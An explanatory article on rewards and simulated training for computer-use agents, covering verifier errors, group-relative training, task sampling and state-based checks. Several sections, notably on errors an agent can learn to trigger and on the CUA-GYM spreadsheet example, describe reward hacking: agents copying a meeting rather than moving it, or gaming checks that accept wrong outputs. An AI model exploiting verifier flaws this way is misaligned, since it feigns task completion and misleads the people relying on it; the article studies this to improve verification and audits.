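# Reward design and simulated training for computer-use agents

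## Computer-use agents and how a reward trains them

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in ordinary software by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and similar actions. Because it works through the same interface as people, it can in principle operate any program a person can, including programs that have no other interface for automation. Developers build these agents on large pretrained models that take both text and images, and many then improve them by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Unlike a game of chess, which ends in a win, a loss or a draw, a calendar program has no built-in signal that the user has what they wanted. Someone therefore has to design the score, and the agent will learn whatever behaviour it happens to favour.

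An attempt runs as a loop. The agent receives the user's instruction and a screenshot, writes out some reasoning, and names an action, such as a click at a pair of screen coordinates. Surrounding software performs the click, takes a new screenshot and hands it back. Sager, Meyer and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, describe the loop in standard notation. At time t the computer is in a state s_t. The agent receives an observation o_t and draws an action a_t from its policy π, a probability distribution over actions given the observation and the instruction i:

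a_t ~ π( · | o_t, i)

In practice the policy also needs some memory of earlier screens. Because the agent draws its actions from a distribution, two runs of the same task usually differ, and reinforcement learning depends on that variation.

The observation contains much less information than the state. Sager and colleagues point out that a screenshot may show only the foreground application, while the state covers every process running on the machine. Most of the agents in their survey also take a screenshot only after their own actions, on the assumption that nothing changes in between. That assumption fails when, for example, a new email arrives.

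### What "done" means for a simple request

Suppose a user types: "Move Thursday's project meeting to Friday at 10:00 and tell the attendees." A person would need a minute or two. For the request to count as done, a good deal has to be true afterwards:

- The event that moved is the one the user meant. If it belongs to a weekly series, only this week's meeting moved.
- It starts on Friday at 10:00 in the user's time zone and lasts as long as it did before.
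- The Thursday slot no longer holds it. An agent that creates a Friday event and leaves the old one in place has copied the meeting.
- The attendee list, the room and the video link survive, and so does everything else in the calendar.
- Every attendee has received the new time. An unsent draft doesn't count.
- Nobody outside the meeting has received anything.

The final screenshot confirms very little of this. A week view with the meeting on Friday at 10:00 looks the same whether or not the messages went out. The wording also leaves some choices to whoever builds the score, such as whether an automatic calendar update is enough to "tell" people or whether they should get an email.

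A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, containing the agent's observations, reasoning and actions at each step until it stops or reaches a step limit. The reward is a number given to a trajectory or a single step, and training tries to increase it. A verifier computes the reward. For the meeting request, the verifier could be a program that reads the calendar's database after the attempt, a second model that checks the screenshots, or a person. The environment is everything the agent acts on, meaning the machine, its applications and accounts, and any other people who can change them. Developers mostly train agents in a simulated environment, a resettable copy or imitation of the software with no connection to real accounts, because thousands of practice attempts at this request would otherwise send thousands of emails to real colleagues.

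### One verifier, three uses

A verifier for the meeting task could measure an agent, select examples for it, or train it directly. The code might be the same in each case, but a mistake in it would have different consequences.

In a benchmark, the verifier runs after the agent has finished, and the result isn't used to train the agent. If the verifier wrongly accepts one failed attempt in twenty, the published success rate is a little too high.

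For imitation, developers collect attempts by people or by a stronger model, discard those that the verifier rejects, and train the agent to reproduce the rest. A failed attempt that the verifier accepts (a false positive) does some harm, because the agent is trained to reproduce it too. The harm is limited because the set of demonstrations is fixed and the bad one is a single item in it.

Reinforcement learning removes that limit. The verifier scores the agent's own attempts, training shifts the agent towards whatever scored well, and the updated agent produces the next batch of attempts. If the agent happens to exploit a mistake in the verifier, the same behaviour will be rewarded again in later rounds, so training can make behaviour that was rare and accidental become common.

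A project by the University of Hong Kong and Alibaba's Qwen team used all three. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first ran Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their training tasks and kept 3,578 successful trajectories as demonstrations. They then ran reinforcement learning on 10,858 tasks, each with a program that computes its reward. On OSWorld-Verified, a separate benchmark with its own tasks and checks, the smaller model's score rose from 54.5% to 62.1% and the larger model's from 62.2% to 72.6%. Higher training rewards alone would not show whether the agent had got better at computer tasks or only at satisfying the reward programs.

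The step from a reward to a change in the model goes through what is here called group-relative training. The agent attempts one task several times from the same starting state, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the agent tries to move the meeting eight times, and the verifier gives 1 to the two attempts that succeed and 0 to the other six. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful trajectories more probable and the failed ones less so. Advantages depend only on differences within the group, so if all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the rewards give no direction for adjusting the parameters.

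The advantage applies to the whole trajectory, so it doesn't distinguish correct actions from mistakes. If the agent moves the event correctly but then leaves out the attendees, every action in that attempt gets an advantage of −0.58, including the correct clicks.

Wang and colleagues use a version called Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which they chose for its stability with their type of model. GSPO weights each attempt by the ratio of its probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that produced it, adjusted for length. It clips this ratio so that one batch cannot change the model very much, and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The better-known GRPO uses the same group comparison.

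### Why mathematics and code came first

This kind of training had its early successes in mathematics and programming, where checks already existed. A mathematics answer can be compared with a known solution, and a programming exercise often comes with tests. For computer use, Wang and colleagues instead describe a training item as a triple of a task instruction, an executable starting state and a reward function. Each part takes substantial engineering, and they estimate that writing one triple by hand takes hours of expert work.

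Most of the difficulty is in making the parts consistent. The meeting request needs a calendar that contains a project meeting on Thursday, attendees with addresses, and a mail system that can deliver to them. The verifier has to check that same event and those same attendees. If the setup script puts the meeting on Wednesday, no agent can do what the instruction describes. If it adds a second project meeting on Thursday, the instruction becomes ambiguous, and a verifier that accepts only one of the two will reject a reasonable attempt at the other. And if the event is already on Friday at 10:00, a careless check of the start time will reward an agent that leaves the calendar unchanged.

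Other kinds of data avoid some of this work but have drawbacks. Recordings of successful work are good for imitation, but they contain no reward function to score new attempts. A vision-language model can judge almost any task, but Wang and colleagues argue that its noisy verdicts destabilise training, though they have some stake in this claim because they are presenting an alternative. They had coding agents write the instruction, starting state and reward for each task from a common specification, which produced 32,112 tasks across 110 environments.

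### From World of Bits to the present

The idea of training agents this way predates the models that made it practical. OpenAI released a training environment called Universe in 2016 and the paper *World of Bits* in 2017. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, the paper reported that supervised and reinforcement learning produced adequate results in its test environments, but that a large gap remained between agents and people.

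Those early settings were also rather artificial. MiniWoB++, a benchmark from the same period, consists of small tasks with unrealistically uniform HTML, the code behind a web page. Agents that read the HTML did well on it, but Sager and colleagues report that such agents succeeded less than 10% of the time on Mind2Web, a benchmark drawn from realistic websites. They also describe a later shift from specialised agents trained by reinforcement learning to agents built on large pretrained models, and from reading page code to reading screenshots. Desktop computers got little attention for a long time. Only 10 of the 87 agents in their survey, which covers papers from 2018 to 2024, were built for desktops.

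OpenAI's ChatGPT agent of 2025 combined the two lines of work. Casey Chu, one of its developers, said in an interview reported by The Decoder that the computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2". The agent started from a pretrained model, which, according to his colleague Issa Fulford, has to be able to complete tasks at a basic level before reinforcement learning can begin. OpenAI then let agents practise on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once and rewarded the result, without telling them which tool to use when. Chu guessed that the computing power had grown roughly 100,000-fold since 2017.

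A third developer, Edward Sun, said that the team could reliably improve the model at a task "as long as you can grade the task". This is weak evidence, because he was describing his own product and the remark isn't backed by an experiment. But it fairly describes the assumption behind the method, and the meeting request shows that grading a task can be harder than the remark suggests.

### Where agents stand now

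The usual benchmark for short tasks is OSWorld, from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong. The lab released the original version in April 2024, according to its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Each task gives the agent an instruction and a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a Linux operating system, and an evaluation function checks whether the attempt passed. At first, people succeeded almost six times as often as agents. The lab released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025.

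Progress since then has been fast. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results as of August 7, 2026, shows that OpenAI's computer-use-preview scored 30.5% in July 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% a year later, both with a limit of 100 steps. An agent framework from Intelligence Indeed reached 90.2%, but it can also act by writing code, so its score doesn't measure clicking and typing alone. All three scores are all-or-nothing, and the tasks are fairly easy. Epoch AI, a research institute, interprets a near-perfect result on OSWorld as the ability to carry out simple, realistic tasks in Linux.

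OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, is much harder. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. Epoch AI defines binary accuracy as the share of tasks in which an agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints it passes per task.

*OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's partners, lists Claude Opus 5 first on the all-or-nothing measure at 44.33% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 second at 39.25%. Their partial scores are 77.67% and 69.56%. Opus 5 earns full marks on 44.33% of the tasks, so to average 77.67% it must satisfy about 60% of the checkpoints in the tasks it fails. Whether that partial work is useful to the user depends on which checkpoints are missing. An agent that moves the meeting but tells nobody has met most of the conditions listed above,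 but the attendees don't know about the change and so still come on Thursday.

The newest figures are for a successor, OSWorld 2.1. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed partial scores on the benchmark's offline set of 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's all-or-nothing score is far lower, at 55%, compared with 53% for the best earlier Claude model. Both all-or-nothing scores are second-hand, from the blogger thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

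None of these OSWorld 2 scores is very reliable to within a few points. Snorkel AI lists another result for Opus 5 at the same effort setting, with 31.43% of tasks complete and a partial score of 68.31%, and doesn't explain the difference. Changes to the benchmark may partly explain it. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, warns that the June and August releases of OSWorld 2.0 differ in tasks and grading, and that many entries are reported by the developers themselves.

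The broad pattern looks more reliable. Completion rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, and Snorkel AI finds that agents do badly when a task depends on information that is out of view or changes during the task. They repeat earlier work, miss updates, or continue with a plan that no longer fits the state of the computer.

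## How much a reward can teach an agent

In group-relative training, an agent learns from differences between the rewards for several attempts at the same task. How much it can learn depends on the reward's validity, reliability, density and discrimination. A high-signal reward does well on all four. Rewards fall short on each for different reasons, so fixing one may not improve another.

A reward is valid if it measures the task the user set, and reliable if the verifier applies its criterion correctly, whether or not the criterion is a good one. Suppose the verifier for the meeting request checks only that the event's start time in the calendar database is Friday at 10:00. It will read the time correctly on every attempt, but it will also give full marks to an agent that told none of the attendees. A vision-language model instructed to check the messages as well as the calendar applies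 a more valid criterion, but it will sometimes misread a screenshot. Both faults lead verifiers to accept failed attempts. In *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that a better judge fixes only the misreadings, not a badly chosen criterion.

Density is how often the agent receives a reward during an attempt. A single number after a 50-step attempt doesn't show which steps helped, but a number at each milestone gives some indication. Discrimination is how well the reward separates the agent's own attempts from one another, so it depends on the agent as well as the verifier. Even with a flawless verifier, the reward has no discrimination when the attempts at a task all fail or all succeed. Density doesn't guarantee discrimination. In *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), agents received partial credit from a checklist, and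 small models still often produced groups in which every attempt had the same reward.

### Groups that teach nothing

Discrimination is the easiest of the four to calculate. Suppose the agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its attempts are independent, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the verifier makes no mistakes. In a group of G attempts, all of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Either way every advantage is zero, so

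share of groups that teach nothing = p^G + (1 − p)^G

With G = 8 and p = 0.05, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.95^8, so the share is about 66%. At p = 0.5, the share is 2 × 0.5^8, or about 0.8%.

| Success rate | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% or 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 20% or 80% | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |

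The formula works for one task at a time. Applying it to the average success rate across tasks of varying difficulty underestimates the share of groups that teach nothing. If an agent always solves one task and never solves another, its average success rate is 50%, and the formula predicts that 0.8% of groups will teach nothing, when in fact none of them will teach anything. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, prove that a mixture of difficulties never produces a smaller share of such groups than its average success rate predicts. They also tested Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. For its mean success rate of 32.5%, the formula predicts that 56% of groups of two will teach nothing. The actual share was 90%, because the model never solved 57.5% of the problems in the sample and always solved another 22.5%.

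Larger groups help but require more attempts. Nie and colleagues found that 200 steps of training with groups of four raised accuracy on the test problems only from 25.5% to 28.4%, while groups of eight raised it to 81.7%. They also tried giving every success +1 and every failure −1, regardless of how the rest of the group did. A group of failures then pushes the model away from what it has just done, and accuracy with groups of four reached 73.8%. The model can therefore learn from a group of failures, but comparing each reward with the group mean discards that information.

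This remedy probably suits computer use less well than short mathematics problems, because a fixed −1 also penalizes every correct click in a long failed attempt. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* warns that this can suppress useful sub-skills, such as correct navigation before a later mistake.

No group size helps with a task that the agent never solves. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that, in a simplified mathematical model of GRPO, a success probability of exactly zero stays at zero. For such tasks, *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) reviews remedies that include revising failed attempts with the help of known answers and guiding the agent towards actions it would rarely try by itself.

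### Choosing tasks of middling difficulty

All this favours training on tasks that the agent solves about half the time. Useless groups are rarest on these tasks, and each update raises the success rate more. In Rad and colleagues' model, with a perfect verifier, the success rate p rises at a speed proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5. The agent therefore improves about one-twelfth as fast on a task it solves 5% of the time as on one it solves 50% of the time.

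Amazon AGI Lab's training recipe starts from a model that already reasons well and mixes general reasoning data with web tasks, in both supervised training and reinforcement learning. A sampler tracks the agent's recent success rate on each task and favors tasks in a middle band, such as roughly 30–70%. With groups of eight attempts, at most about 6% of the groups in that band would give the agent nothing to learn from. The sampler keeps adjusting its choices because a task's difficulty changes as the agent learns. The lab also wants requests to be specific. For example, asking for the cheapest blue cotton shirt in size M forces the agent to search, filter and compare prices, while "Buy a shirt" is too vague.

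The recipe gives failed attempts partial credit where the verifier can recognise milestones, and it stops very long failures from dominating an update just because they contain more text. The lab reports no experiment comparing its 30–70% band with any other, so the band is best read as a practitioners' rule of thumb.

Other teams use similar rules. *SCALECUA* (2026) runs the agent on every task before training, discards tasks with success rates outside a range such as 10–90%, and weights the rest by a bell curve centred on 50%. It fills a fifth of each batch by uniform sampling to preserve exploration, and reports faster convergence than with uniform sampling alone. *OS-Helix* (2026) adopts the same idea, using a running average of each task's success rate. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) uses some trial attempts to select tasks on which the outcomes differ.

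A developer can also wait until the group is complete. *HybridCUA* (2026) drops every group whose rewards are all equal, which wastes the attempts and makes the amount of usable data vary from batch to batch. *Orchard* (2026) instead repeats the same task until it can assemble a group with the desired share of successes. This makes hard tasks usable but can take many attempts. At a success rate of 5%, the first success takes 20 attempts on average.

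The timing of the selection seems to matter too. *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025) started with an agent that scored 27.1% on OSWorld-Verified. With the always-solved and never-solved tasks removed once, before training, the score stalled at around 29.1% and then fell considerably. The full method, which filters during training, peaked above 34.9%. One would expect this if moderately difficult tasks become easy as the agent improves, but it is a single comparison, with attempts limited to 15 steps.

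### Random errors shrink the differences

So far the verifier has made no mistakes. Let f be its false-positive rate, the probability that it accepts a failed attempt, and m its false-negative rate, the probability that it rejects a successful one. An attempt can earn a reward of 1 by succeeding and passing the check, with probability p(1 − m), or by failing and passing anyway, with probability (1 − p)f. Adding the two gives

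expected reward = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − f − m)

The f at the front is the same for every policy, so it cancels when two policies are compared. If the policies succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, their expected rewards differ by (p₂ − p₁)(1 − f − m). With f = 0.22 and m = 0.1, the factor is 0.68, so a ten-percentage-point improvement in success rate raises the average reward by only 6.8 points. With f = 0.01 and the same m, the increase would be 8.9 points.

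Group-relative training subtracts the group mean, which cancels the leading f, but it also divides by the standard deviation, which accepted failures change. Under Rad and colleagues' formula, at p = 0.1, the average advantage of successes is about 3.3 higher than that of failures with a perfect verifier, but only 1.5 higher with a verifier that has f = 0.22 and m = 0.1. So the loss on a hard task is worse than the factor of 0.68 implies.

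Rad and colleagues show that the agent improves if 1 − f − m is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. While it stays positive, random errors slow the agent's learning but don't change where it ends up. They tested this by training a small model to write Python programs and artificially flipping rewards, and performance switched between improving and getting worse at zero.

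This result holds only if the errors are random, the agent sometimes succeeds, and, as Gupta and Joshi note, training does not penalise the agent for drifting from a reference model. Many set-ups, including the one in *CUA-GYM*, do have that penalty. Training budgets are also finite, so a delay in learning can become a permanent loss.

In mathematics experiments, reversing some of the rewards affected two models very differently. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although the theory predicts slower learning in that case.

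Errors also interfere with the choice of tasks, because a sampler can use only the apparent success rate, f + p(1 − f − m), and not p itself. A task that the agent never completes has an apparent rate of f. If that rate is 0.3, the task falls within Amazon's band, so the agent will practise it often and receive reward only for failures.

The same equation can be used to correct the rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) trained agents with a model judge that saw the instruction and the final screenshot. They estimated f and m on a separate set of labelled tasks and replaced each reward r by (r − f)/(1 − f − m), whose average equals the true success rate. With a separate agent for each operating system, success on OSWorld rose from 28.3% to 41.8% with raw rewards and to 43.2% with corrected ones. On Windows Agent Arena,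 it rose from 33.1% to 35.7% with raw rewards and to 44.2% with corrected ones.

It isn't obvious why the correction helps so much. For any one operating system, it subtracts one constant from every reward and divides the result by another, so it never changes which of two attempts scores higher. In group-relative training it would cancel out completely. Sumyk and Kosovan used PPO, an older algorithm that estimates its baseline with a separate network. There the correction changes the size of the updates, which may account for part of the gain. They also acknowledge that f and m may shift as the agent improves, and that the correction doesn't make the reward denser.

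### Errors in filtered demonstrations

False positives do more damage when a developer uses the verifier to collect examples for imitation, because what matters then is the share of accepted attempts that are correct:

correct share = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

Suppose the agent completes the meeting request in 10% of attempts and the verifier rejects a tenth of those successes. Out of 1,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 90 of the 100 successes. With f = 0.22, it also accepts 198 of the 900 failures, so only about 31% of the demonstrations are correct. With f = 0.01, it accepts 9 failures, and about 91% are correct. If the agent succeeded half the time, even the verifier with f = 0.22 would give a set that is about 80% correct. A verifier that seems adequate on easy tasks can therefore accept mostly incorrect demonstrations on hard ones.

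According to Gupta and Joshi, there is still disagreement over whether developers should prioritise this share, known as precision, or the quantity 1 − f − m. The arithmetic suggests that the answer depends partly on the training method. Imitation needs high precision, while reinforcement learning can work without it as long as successes earn more reward than failures on average and the errors remain random.

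### Errors the agent can learn to trigger

Real verifiers often make systematic errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on some feature of the attempt, such as its format or a particular word. An agent can learn to produce that feature.

Suppose the verifier for the meeting request checks only that the event appears on Friday at 10:00. Of eight attempts, one moves the meeting and notifies everybody, one creates a copy on Friday and leaves the original on Thursday, and six change nothing. The verifier accepts the first two, and each gets an advantage of +1.73. Because the verifier accepts the copy every time, training makes copying more common, whereas random errors would reward different failures in different groups and no single kind would gain much. As copying becomes more common, f rises, and the formula with a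 constant f no longer applies. If copying is easier than doing the whole job, it may replace the correct behaviour. Once all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero, so the agent gets no training signal to notify anybody.

Egashira and colleagues produced these effects deliberately, using arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct verifier, their models improved from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random errors in the verifier delayed the improvement but had little effect on the final level. Then they made the verifier accept wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, and progress stalled.

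Gupta and Joshi report that when the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. The results differed because "Certainly" usually opened an ordinary, mostly correct solution, whereas "python" led the model to write code it couldn't run and invent the output. So the result depends on how often the agent already shows the triggering behaviour and on whether that behaviour goes with good or bad work.

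A low error rate before training is therefore only weak evidence that training will go well. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses only on one side of the correct answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but the results were worse, probably because the reward now pushed the model's estimates in one direction. Systematic false negatives were less harmful. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

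*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when reward rises while success falls. RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for training on automatic checks. If a is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, h is the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, and the verifier has no false negatives, then true success is a(1 − h). Training increases a, but true success still falls if h rises fast enough. For instance, if a rose from 50% to 90% while h rose from 20% to 60%, true success would fall from 40% to 36%.

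In their analysis, h changes for two reasons. First, accepted failures contribute to the update in proportion to their number, so a large wrong share tends to grow. Second, a change that favours correct attempts over rejected ones may favour accepted failures even more, or it may favour them less and so slow or reverse the growth. The starting share therefore matters. In a simple simulation, true success improved when 10% of accepted attempts were wrong at the start, and declined throughout when 50% were.

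Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect accepted errors from the training record alone, even if it includes every attempt, reward and parameter update. Two tasks can have the same verifier even though all accepted attempts are correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Since training uses only the verifier's output, it runs identically on both tasks and produces the same record. In the meeting example, a verifier that doesn't check outgoing mail gives the same rewards whether or not the user wanted the attendees told. More data from that verifier won't show which the user wanted, so someone who knows what the request means has to check.

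Moya and colleagues call such checks audits and use their results to steer training away from accepted errors. They tested the method on a small language model that had to replace a series of digits, with a verifier that checked only the last two. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When audits covered about a quarter of accepted answers, 95.2% were correct. The set-up encouraged cheating in both cases, because each prompt contained a wrong answer with the right final digits and the model had already learned from examples of copying it. The theory assumes a fixed verifier, no false negatives and an idealised, continuous form of training. Its guarantee that audits reduce accepted errors also assumes that the audits cover all such errors.

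Not every systematic error leads to this. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programming tasks with incomplete tests. The reward during training was inflated, but accuracy on new tasks hardly changed, and the agent didn't exploit the gaps in the tests further over 800 steps. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the agent can find the error and repeat it.

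The evidence for that conclusion is narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical. They say that no training studies of verifiers for agents exist yet. Sumyk and Kosovan's experiment is at least a partial exception, but it treats the judge's errors as random, so it can't show whether a computer-use agent would learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring f and m on the agent's own attempts at the start and end of training, and recording a trusted measure of success alongside the reward. For the meeting request, that could mean checking the attendees' inboxes for a sample of accepted attempts at each stage.

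## Rewards computed from the final state of the computer

A state check is a program that reads files, databases or application state after the agent stops, and computes the reward from what it finds. Looking in the attendees' inboxes is one example. A state check does not use the agent's account of what it did, and it normally gives the same state the same score. State checks are hard to write because someone has to decide in advance which facts about the computer count as success.

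### A check for the meeting request

Three conditions cover most of what the user wants: the event has moved, every attendee has a message with the right time, and nothing else has changed. In pseudocode:

```
before = snapshot(calendar, all mailboxes)
run the agent
save open files and wait for mail to arrive
after = snapshot(calendar, all mailboxes)

old = before.events[MEETING_ID]
new = after.events.get(MEETING_ID)
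target = Friday 10:00 in the user's time zone

moved = new exists
        and new.start == target
        and new.length == old.length

told = for every person in old.attendees:
           some new message in that person's inbox
           names the meeting and gives the target time

allowed = { start, end and modification time of MEETING_ID,
            new messages from the user to old.attendees }
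untouched = every difference between before and after is in allowed

reward = 1 if moved and told and untouched, else 0
```

MEETING_ID is the internal identifier that the setup script recorded when it created the event.

Suppose an agent deletes the Thursday event, creates a new one on Friday at 10:00 with the same title and attendees, and emails everybody. Four people had accepted the original invitation, and a fifth had replied that she would join by phone. If the calendar normally keeps replies when a meeting moves, the agent has lost all five replies, even though the calendar looks right on the screen. The program gives it 0 because the event with the original identifier no longer exists. If the program's author had searched for the event by title instead, `moved` and `told` would both be true, and only `untouched` would detect the loss.

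That last condition is also the hardest to write, because software changes a lot of data on its own. The calendar updates a modification time, the mail program saves a copy of each message under Sent, and some calendars reset everyone's reply when an event's time changes. If `allowed` leaves out any of these changes, the check rejects every correct attempt. But the check will accept attempts that did damage if `allowed` is too broad. The version above allows any new message to an attendee, so an agent that sent each attendee twenty emails would still earn the full reward.

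The condition on messages is hard to check for a different reason. "Friday, 10:00" and "10 am on Friday" mean the same thing, but a program that searches for one will reject a message that uses the other.

### Checks written by hand

The original OSWorld benchmark has a check of this kind for each of its 369 tasks, all written by people. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, divide the work into stages. When the agent stops, the system first does some post-processing, such as saving a file or reopening an application, so that the relevant data is available to read. A getter function then extracts the part of the state that matters, and an evaluator function turns it into a score between 0 and 1. In one task the agent has to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser. The getter retrieves the cookie data, and the evaluator looks for any that belong to Amazon. (If it looks for nothing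 else, an agent that wipes every cookie in the browser also passes.)

The state can be difficult to read. Xie and colleagues opened debugging ports in Chrome and the VLC media player, wrote extensions for the VS Code editor, and sometimes needed reverse-engineering tools, for instance to decrypt account information in the Thunderbird mail program. When the right answer changes over time, as a researcher's citation count does, the getter fetches the current value from the web during the check.

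Thirty of the tasks are impossible, usually because they ask for a feature the software doesn't have. The agent earns the reward on these by declaring failure. An agent that declared failure on every task would therefore score 8.1%, which is higher than the 5.8% scored by the best agent working from screenshots alone in the original paper.

Each check took about two hours to write and examine, and each starting state about one hour. Two authors who hadn't written a given task then attempted it, and the team spent over 400 hours on four further rounds of checks. The whole benchmark took nine computer science students about 1,800 hours, or nearly five hours per task. Xie and colleagues still expected some false positives and false negatives.

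### Comparing the whole database

A developer can check that nothing else has changed without listing every permitted change in advance. In *Fara-1.5* (2026), Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft built six synthetic websites, including an email client and a calendar, and kept each site's data in a database they control. They record the database before and after an attempt, and a tool called sqldiff lists every row that differs. A language model then checks whether the list matches only the change the task intended.

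If an agent moves the meeting, the list would contain one altered event and some new messages. If it deletes and recreates the meeting, the list would also show a deleted event, five deleted replies and five new attendee entries with no reply. The model can read about the loss in the list instead of having to notice it on a screenshot. It can also recognise a new modification time as harmless without anyone having specified that in advance.

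Some tasks, such as finding out when the next project meeting is, don't change the computer's state. For these, Awadallah and colleagues prepare a reference answer, or a database query that produces one, when they create the task. They then compare the agent's reply with the reference answer.

The method combines a complete record of the changes with a fallible judgement about them. Awadallah and colleagues report that this judgement is less noisy than the Universal Verifier's, the model judge they use on live websites, where they can't read the database. This is one reason they prefer the synthetic version of a task whenever they can build one. But they use the verdicts to select demonstrations for imitation, so their results don't show how reliable the judge would be if an agent were trained to satisfy it through reinforcement learning.

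### Building the check automatically

At OSWorld's rate of nearly five hours per task, 32,112 tasks would take about 157,000 hours, or 78 years of full-time work. Wang and colleagues gave the job to coding agents in *CUA-GYM*. They split it between two agents because an agent that writes both the solution and the reward tends to check that its own procedure ran, when it should be checking that the task is complete. Applied to the meeting request, their method works like this:

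1. The Generator reads the instruction and a description of the people, files and application data that the task needs. It writes one script for the starting state, with the meeting on Thursday, and another for the solved state, with the meeting on Friday and the messages delivered. It runs them on two virtual machines.
2. The Discriminator reads the same instruction and description, and writes a reward program that splits the task into parts and adds up a score from 0 to 1. It can inspect the state of the two machines but cannot open the Generator's scripts or working folder.
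3. The Orchestrator tests the result. Both setup scripts must run without errors, the starting state must score exactly 0, and the solved state must score exactly 1. An automatic scan must also find no forbidden shortcuts in the reward program, such as returning a fixed success score or awarding points because a file exists without examining its contents.
4. If a condition fails, the Discriminator writes up what went wrong and the agents try again. After five failed rounds the Orchestrator drops the task. According to Wang and colleagues, most of the dropped tasks have ambiguous or impossible instructions that no rewriting of the scripts would fix.

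A task that passes this loop is consistent, but it may still be unclear or unsolvable. Several language models from different families therefore vote on whether to keep it, and a task with a majority stays, sometimes with a reworded instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts the task several times. The reward program scores each attempt, as does a vision-language model that looks at the final screenshot. Wang and colleagues remove tasks if every attempt fails on both scores, keep fewer of those solved right away, and send a task back for repair if the two scores differ too much on average. The vote removed about 3,100 tasks and the trial attempts another 1,278, together about 12% of those that had passed the loop, which left 32,112 tasks.

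The reward program in one published example can still score answers incorrectly. The task is to write spreadsheet formulas with the TEXT function that pad employee numbers to five digits, so that 42 becomes 00042. The program tests whether each formula starts with `=TEXT(`, contains the characters `00000`, and refers to the right cell. An agent that writes `=TEXT(A2,"000000")`, and so on down the column, wrongly turns 42 into 000042 but gets full marks, because six zeros also contain five zeros. An agent that writes `=IF(A2="","",TEXT(A2,"00000"))` gets the right answer and sensibly leaves blank rows blank, but earns only 0.3 because its formulas start with `=IF(`.

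Neither fault shows up in the Orchestrator's test, since the untouched spreadsheet scores 0 and the Generator's solution scores 1. The program also never checks that the original employee numbers remain. In another published example, about VS Code settings, an agent could similarly erase the user's other settings without lowering its score.

### Results of training on the generated checks

Training on these tasks raised the OSWorld-Verified score of the smaller model by 7.6 percentage points and that of the larger model by 10.4, so the rewards were evidently good enough to learn from, despite faults like those in the spreadsheet example. If the agent were mainly exploiting errors in the rewards, we would expect the training reward to rise while the benchmark score stalled. Wang and colleagues report no sign of this in smaller comparison runs.

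These gains include the effect of warming up the models on demonstrations before reinforcement learning. For the smaller model, the gain probably did not come from the warm-up, because in the comparison runs the warmed-up model started at about 53%, slightly below the original model.

Wang and colleagues changed the standard GSPO formula slightly. They set the penalty for drifting from a reference model to zero. They also subtracted the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, because dividing would magnify differences that may be accidental when attempts have nearly equal scores.

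The largest runs used a single random seed each because they needed so much compute (the larger model trained for about five days on 512 GPUs), so the variation between repeated runs is unknown. The benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, also closely resembles the training tasks. Some of the same researchers built both, the reward programs follow OSWorld's format, and both mostly score the final state. A higher score can therefore show that the agent completes more tasks of this kind, but it would not reveal whether the agent had become more careless in how it completes them.

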